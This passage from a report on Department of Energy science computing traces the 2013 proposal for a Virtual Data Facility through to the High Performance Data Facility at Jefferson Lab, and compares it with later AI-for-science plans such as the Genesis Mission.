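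Arthur Bland, a project director at Oak Ridge's computing centre, suggested instead that as much data as possible should stay at the facility that produced it. He said that nobody could store everything for ever.

### Connecting instruments to supercomputers

The department did not build the VDF as proposed, but its laboratories went ahead with parts of the idea. By March 2013 ASCR was testing how distance affected connections between instruments and computing centres. The link from SLAC, home of the Linac Coherent Light Source, to NERSC worked well, but more distant users still needed individual arrangements. Giles's group expected projects at Berkeley's Advanced Light Source to send up to 5 gigabits per second to remote supercomputers and get images back almost immediately.

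Berkeley Lab came to call this arrangement a "superfacility", meaning an instrument, a network and a supercomputer that scientists can use as one system. In an early demonstration, researchers sent X-ray measurements of solar-cell materials from the Advanced Light Source to NERSC and to Oak Ridge's Titan supercomputer for analysis during the experiment. In autumn 2015, ASCR held a workshop on managing and analysing experimental and observational data. One difficulty was that supercomputers usually run jobs from a queue, while a scientist with a few days at a beamline needs an answer at once. Berkeley Lab ran a larger superfacility project from 2019 to 2022 to automate more of these connections.

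The department's Integrated Research Infrastructure (IRI) programme extends the approach to all of ASCR's facilities. It develops common rules and software so that a scientist can log in, move data and run an analysis at several sites without a separate arrangement for each. This resembles the access layer in the 2013 proposal. The Department of Energy's *Advanced Scientific Computing Research* budget document for 2027 lists only $3.1 million for IRI in 2026 and requests $5.8 million for 2027. The storage and analysis systems became a separate, much larger project.

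### The High Performance Data Facility

The Department of Energy formally accepted the need for a High Performance Data Facility (HPDF) in August 2020. In October 2023 it chose the Thomas Jefferson National Accelerator Facility, a nuclear physics laboratory in Newport News, Virginia, to lead the project with Berkeley Lab. The department expected the project to cost $300 million to $500 million in total. The two laboratories would build a central "hub", and partnerships with other institutions would form the "spokes". Peterson (2023), in *Jefferson Lab to Lead DOE High Performance Data Facility*, traced the need for the facility to ASCAC's work in 2013. That supports a connection with the VDF, although ASCAC argued for a data facility but did not design this one.

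The department approves large projects in stages called critical decisions, or CDs. It accepts the need for a project at CD-0, settles the general design and cost range at CD-1, fixes the budget and schedule at CD-2, and allows construction to begin at CD-3. The August 2020 decision was CD-0. In late 2024 the team was still working towards CD-1, according to Newswise's *Kate Petersen Mace Selected as High Performance Data Facility Project Director*. It is unclear whether the project has passed that stage since. The Department of Energy's *High Performance Data Facility (HPDF) Project* sheet gives only the CD-0 cost range, but the 2027 budget request includes money to pursue CD-2 and CD-3 together.

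Funding has been small so far. The HPDF received $16 million in 2026 to complete its design, and the department has requested $32 million for 2027. The budget tables imply another $8 million in 2025, the difference between the total for "production computing" and NERSC's share of it. The three years total $56 million, or 11 to 19 per cent of the expected cost. To spend even $300 million by the end of 2030, the project would need roughly $80 million a year from 2028, not counting anything it received before 2025. The department may install the equipment in phases, so the facility could start work before it is complete.

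On 12 June 2026, officials broke ground on a building that Virginia is paying for. *Jefferson Lab breaks ground on $49M data center* (Janney, 2026) reported that the 30,000-square-foot building had about $43 million in state funding and $6 million in seed money. Construction was due to start later that year and take about 18 months, and the HPDF was expected to be operating in 2030. The Department of Energy's *Jefferson Lab Data Center (JLDC) Project* sheet describes the state-funded part as a shell, with walls, a roof, basic lighting and minimal heating and air conditioning. The ceremony therefore did not mean that the department had approved construction of the HPDF itself.

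### How the designs differ

| | VDF, as proposed in 2013 | HPDF, as planned in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main sites | Argonne, Oak Ridge and NERSC | A hub led by Jefferson Lab with Berkeley Lab, and partners elsewhere |
| Location of data | Added storage at the computing centres | Mainly the facilities that produced the data |
| New building | None proposed | A 30,000-square-foot data centre |
| Common access | Part of the facility | Shared with the IRI programme |
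| Cost | No estimate, but at least $100 million under Brinkman's rule | $300 million to $500 million |

The biggest change is where the data stay, which follows Bland's suggestion. Jefferson Lab's director, Jens Dilling, justified it with the 2013 report's central argument: "Moving data is super expensive and complicated." His laboratory's computers are meant to help scientists find and combine data from the department's 28 research facilities.

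WHRO's *Jefferson Lab breaks ground on powerful new computing center* (2026) went further, reporting that the building would store no data. This is probably too strong. The Department of Energy's *CX-034458* (2025), an environmental notice for the building, lists data storage equipment among its contents, and Berkeley Lab includes storage among the HPDF's planned services. Most likely, permanent collections will stay where they are and the hub will hold data that people are working on. Scientists will still have to move some data to combine them, so the new design reduces the problem Huntoon raised but doesn't remove it.

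### Why it has taken so long

If the HPDF opens in 2030, it will be 17 years after ASCAC proposed the VDF. The department took more than seven of those years to formally accept the need, most likely because the VDF was an attractive idea without a design or a budget. The three upgrades that ASCAC graded as ready in 2013 fared better. Argonne, Oak Ridge and NERSC have all installed new supercomputers since then, and ESnet is running the sixth generation of its network.

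The question of who should pay probably made matters worse. Most of the instruments belonged to Office of Science programmes other than ASCR. Giles had wanted the users to pay, but the HPDF is now in ASCR's budget, where it competes with supercomputers. In 2026 the centres at Argonne and Oak Ridge received $513 million, 32 times as much as the HPDF. The superfacility work may also have made a new facility seem less urgent, since it let some of the most demanding experiments use existing machines.

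Since 2020 the delay has come more from procedure and money. The department took just over three years to choose a laboratory after it accepted the need for the facility, and the project was still in design in 2026. The department's plans for AI have made the project more urgent, but the software problem that led to the VDF's B+ for near-term readiness remains. Sean Hearne, who heads the university association that helps run Jefferson Lab, told WHRO at the ground-breaking that researchers would still have to put their data into a common form.

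## How the argument compares with later plans for AI in science

Researchers have to put their data into a common form partly because the Department of Energy now wants to train AI on them. Its main AI programme, the Genesis Mission, links supercomputers, experimental facilities and scientific data in one system, which resembles what ASCAC recommended in 2013. The subcommittee foresaw much of the equipment that such a programme would need, but it wrote little about learning from data, and there is little evidence that later planners worked from its report.

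### Machine learning under another name

The text of the 2013 report does not use the terms "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence". The closest term is the label "Learning Models" in the diagram of how scientists collect data, mine them and plan the next experiment. The diagram came from a talk Alok Choudhary gave in July 2012, and the subcommittee did not explain the label.

ASCAC wrote instead about "data mining" and "predictive modeling", for example to forecast extreme weather, and both overlap with machine learning. The subcommittee based its hardware argument on MineBench, a set of data-mining programs that included two standard machine-learning methods, a support vector machine and a naive Bayes classifier. So part of the case for new memory systems was already based on machine learning.

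The 2013 report comes closest to current practice when it suggests, in only one sentence, that data-driven methods could choose which simulations to run, so that scientists need fewer of them. An engineer who wants to try five values for each of ten engine settings, for example, faces 5^10 combinations, or almost 10 million runs. Researchers now often use active learning to choose among such combinations. They use a model to predict the results of untried runs, then simulate the one expected to be most informative.

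The subcommittee also wrote that the effectiveness of data-driven science was "directly proportional" to the volume and diversity of its data. That was too optimistic, at least for language models. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that ten times as much data reduced a model's prediction error by only about 20 per cent.

The timing explains some of this. A neural network had won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin in autumn 2012, but its importance for physics or biology was not yet obvious. ASCAC did complain that research on data-mining algorithms had fallen far behind research on simulation.

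### From the 2015 order to the AI reports

In July 2015 President Obama ordered a National Strategic Computing Initiative, led by the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense and the National Science Foundation. Its first aim was an exascale computer. Its second was to bring the technologies for simulation and data analysis closer together, which is almost the subcommittee's first recommendation applied to the whole government. The order also covered training, cooperation with industry and the search for new kinds of computer to use once transistors stopped shrinking.

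By 2019 the department's laboratories were planning for after exascale, and more than 1,000 scientists attended four "town hall" meetings on AI. In *AI for Science* (2020), Stevens, Taylor and colleagues reported that AI could speed up simulations, find patterns in experimental data and help control instruments. They wanted research on models that respect physical laws, better-organised training data, and computing that extended from the large centres to the instruments.

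ASCAC produced its own AI report later that year, *Opportunities and Challenges from Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020). The subcommittee, chaired by Tony Hey, proposed a ten-year programme covering applications, algorithms, software and hardware. It also wanted the department to train and keep more AI specialists. Its request was more definite than the 2013 subcommittee's because it asked for one programme with a fixed length.

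The next report, *Advanced Research Directions on AI for Science, Energy, and Security* (2023), followed workshops in summer 2022 that included the department's nuclear weapons laboratories. Carter, Feddema and colleagues organised their case around six uses of AI. Two were surrogate models, which learn to imitate slow simulations, and foundation models, which developers train on a broad collection of data and then adapt to many tasks. The others were designing materials and molecules to order, controlling complex systems such as power grids, running robotic laboratories, and writing software.

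### Documented links and common sources

The 2013 report has stronger links to work on data and supercomputing than to the AI plans. Giles used it in testimony to Congress, and Sarkar (2013), in *Synergistic Challenges in Data-Intensive Science and Extreme Scale Computing*, presented it to a workshop on big data and extreme-scale computing a month after it was finished. That workshop began the series that led to the 2018 study by Andre and colleagues. Slides from NERSC also list the report among studies of scientists' data needs.

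| Later document | Closest match with the 2013 report | Known connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 order | Simulation and data analysis on common technology | None established |
| *AI for Science* (2020) | Shared data infrastructure | Three of its authors had contributed in 2013 |
| ASCAC's AI report (2020) | Joint investment in software and hardware | Same parent committee |
| 2023 report | Joint use of simulation and experiment | One author consulted in 2013 |
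| Genesis Mission | One system for data and computing | One technical leader consulted in 2013 |

Rick Stevens of Argonne, who appears in the last two rows, was one of the nine experts who spoke to the subcommittee. He co-wrote *AI for Science* with Kathy Yelick, who supplied the 2013 growth chart, and David Brown, who had asked for more research on algorithms. Slides from LLNL (2026) name Stevens as deputy technical director of the Genesis Mission. This overlap shows that a small group of people worked on these questions for more than a decade, but not that they took their ideas from the 2013 report, to which they had contributed.

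The 2015 and 2025 presidential orders do not cite the 2013 report, but such orders seldom cite advisory reports, so the omission is little evidence of whether the report influenced them. It is unclear whether the 2020 and 2023 reports cite it.

Much of the similarity comes from common sources, since the 2013 report expressed a view that many people in the field already held. The White House had announced a big-data programme in March 2012, before the subcommittee existed. Hey had co-edited *The Fourth Paradigm* (2009), which popularised the idea that the 2013 subcommittee used to open its case. The department's staff also kept returning to the theme. The report of their 2015 workshop, DOE Office of Science's *Management, Visualization, and Analysis of Experimental and Observational Data (EOD)* (2016), is subtitled "The Convergence of Data and Computing".

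### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. Its goal is to double American scientific productivity in ten years, according to CSIS's *The Genesis Mission*. The Department of Energy leads the work and is building the American Science and Security Platform, which combines supercomputers, AI models, scientific data sets and laboratories. The department had 270 days, until late August 2026, to demonstrate a first version of the platform on at least one national challenge, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *President Launches Genesis Mission for AI Innovation*.

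The programme grew quickly. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects at 369 institutions after one year, along with $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing from partners. One $293 million competition drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. Even if all 297 projects came from that competition, fewer than 6 per cent of submissions succeeded. In July the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) added that other federal agencies would use the department's platform.

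These figures cover money, projects and computers, not discoveries. The department would need an agreed measure of discovery to know whether it had doubled scientific productivity.

The source of the money is also in dispute. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of the early funding came from the department's regular budget, including money for work that the Office of Science already supported. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, noted that the mission began without additional funding. Zhang (2026) wrote in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Darío Gil, the under secretary for science who leads the mission, rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds. If the early money did come from existing programmes, the department had to decide which research mattered less, the kind of choice that the 2013 subcommittee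 avoided.

### The committee that replaced ASCAC

ASCAC did not advise on the Genesis Mission because it no longer existed. In February 2025, President Trump told agencies to close advisory committees that the law did not require. ASCAC and its five sister committees ended on 8 August, according to PRIA's *DOE Terminates Six Committees to Create One Science Advisory Superteam* (2025). Their replacement, the Office of Science Advisory Committee (SCAC), took over their main functions and unfinished work, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Establishes the Office of Science Advisory Committee* (2025).

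Gil appoints the members. Bloomberg Law's *Energy Department Adds AI Experience to New Science Committee* (2026) reported that the first 21 included William Dally of Nvidia and Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind. On 26 March 2026, Gil (2026) asked the chair, Persis Drell of Stanford University, to form a subcommittee to draw up a ten-year plan for the Genesis Mission. He wanted to know what the platform should include, how to choose the national challenges, how to train people and how best to "prioritize resources" across the Office of Science. The plan was due in July, about four months later, whereas the 2013 subcommittee had eight months to answer a narrower question.

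The subcommittee presented its ideas on 17 July, in a session listed on the committee's agenda as an update. *A Genesis Mission Roadmap for AI-Accelerated National Breakthroughs* (Garimella, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a balance of hardware, software and well-managed data, open to universities, laboratories and companies. Its three examples are predicting and manufacturing biological systems, building a fusion pilot plant by 2035, and making permanent magnets without depending on China. These targets are far more specific than anything in the 2013 report. But the overview does not rank the three or estimate their cost, so it leaves Gil's question about priorities largely unanswered.

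### Four points of comparison

The closest match is in shared data infrastructure. Oak Ridge now leads work on the American Science Cloud, a counterpart to the Virtual Data Facility. GovCIO Media & Research's *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government Industry Partnership Model* describes it as a secure environment connecting the department's computers and experimental facilities. The High Performance Data Facility is meant to serve a similar need. The main difference is that ASCAC imagined scientists searching and comparing data sets, while the Genesis planners also want to train models on them.

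Both groups wanted to combine simulations with experimental data. In 2013 the clearest case was neutron science. Garimella and colleagues want to combine data from more than 100 fusion facilities and connect them with simulations. One result would be a "digital twin", a computer model of a particular machine that engineers keep updated with measurements from that machine. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) includes a project of this kind for SPARC, a fusion device that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building.

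They differ on how to make the simulations fast enough. ASCAC expected better computers and more efficient code to provide the 1,000-fold speedup that neutron scientists might need. Garimella and colleagues expect surrogate models to cut some fusion calculations from hours to milliseconds. Going from one hour to one millisecond is a 3.6-million-fold speedup. But a surrogate must be trained on many runs of the original simulation and can fail on conditions unlike those in its training data, so it reduces the need for large simulations without removing it.

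Data-intensive science and exascale computing now share some hardware. According to ALCF's *Genesis Mission*, Argonne's exascale computer, Aurora, supports the AI work as well as conventional simulation. According to ORNL's *The Genesis Mission*, a new AI computer at Oak Ridge called Lux entered the Top500 ranking of supercomputers in November 2026. This supports the 2013 forecast that one industry would supply both fields, although the newest AI chips suit some simulations poorly.

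The later plans match the 2013 report less closely on training. The 2013 subcommittee wanted more specialists who understood both supercomputing and data analysis. Gil asked for an "AI-ready workforce", and the new subcommittee's proposals cover primary school through postdoctoral research. Training more people to use AI tools would not necessarily produce many who can design a simulation and its analysis together.

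### What the subcommittee did not foresee

The 2013 subcommittee treated the products of computing as mainly data, findings and software. A trained model is now also a product, and other scientists can use it without having the data behind it. Sharing models could therefore reduce the need to move data. A model with 10^12 adjustable numbers, stored in 2 bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. ESnet's 2013 network could have sent it across the country in under three minutes, compared with two and a half years for the engine simulation's exabyte. However, the model would leave out most of the detail, and scientists could not recover from it everything they had failed to save. They would also have to train it while the data were still in memory, or store the data first.

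Training AI models has also changed what scientists mean by useful data. ASCAC wanted good records so that people could understand and reproduce old results. It observed that old data had sometimes yielded unexpected knowledge. AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, later became a good example. Its developers trained it on the Protein Data Bank, an archive that biologists had been building since 1971 for other purposes. The program has predicted about 200 million structures. Under the Genesis Mission, scientists also produce data specifically for training. One of the October awards will pay to expand a database of RNA structures fivefold.

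The role of people in experiments has changed more. ASCAC asked for better interfaces and for workflows with a "human in the loop". AI agents, programs that choose and carry out a series of steps, could take over some of that work. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team* describes platform software that is meant to run groups of agents on both open and classified computers. Lawrence Berkeley leads a project to let AI design and operate particle accelerators. For magnet research, Garimella and colleagues set a target of 75 per cent autonomy in routine experiments, with a tenth as many experiments overall. ASCAC also anticipated that results would guide the next experiment, but assumed that a scientist would use them to choose it.

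The department's relationship with companies has also changed. In 2013 ASCAC expected the laboratories to buy commercial technology and adapt it. Now companies share the investment and sometimes lead the research. Oak Ridge leases Lux under an arrangement with the chipmaker AMD, while Nvidia and Oracle are helping Argonne build two AI computers, Solstice and Equinox. These arrangements give scientists new equipment sooner than a normal purchase might, but they also give the companies an interest in the advice the department receives. Mark Papermaster of AMD helped prepare the fusion proposals, and Dally of Nvidia sits on the main committee. The 2013 subcommittee had a member from Google, but Google was not then a partner in a programme the subcommittee was helping plan.
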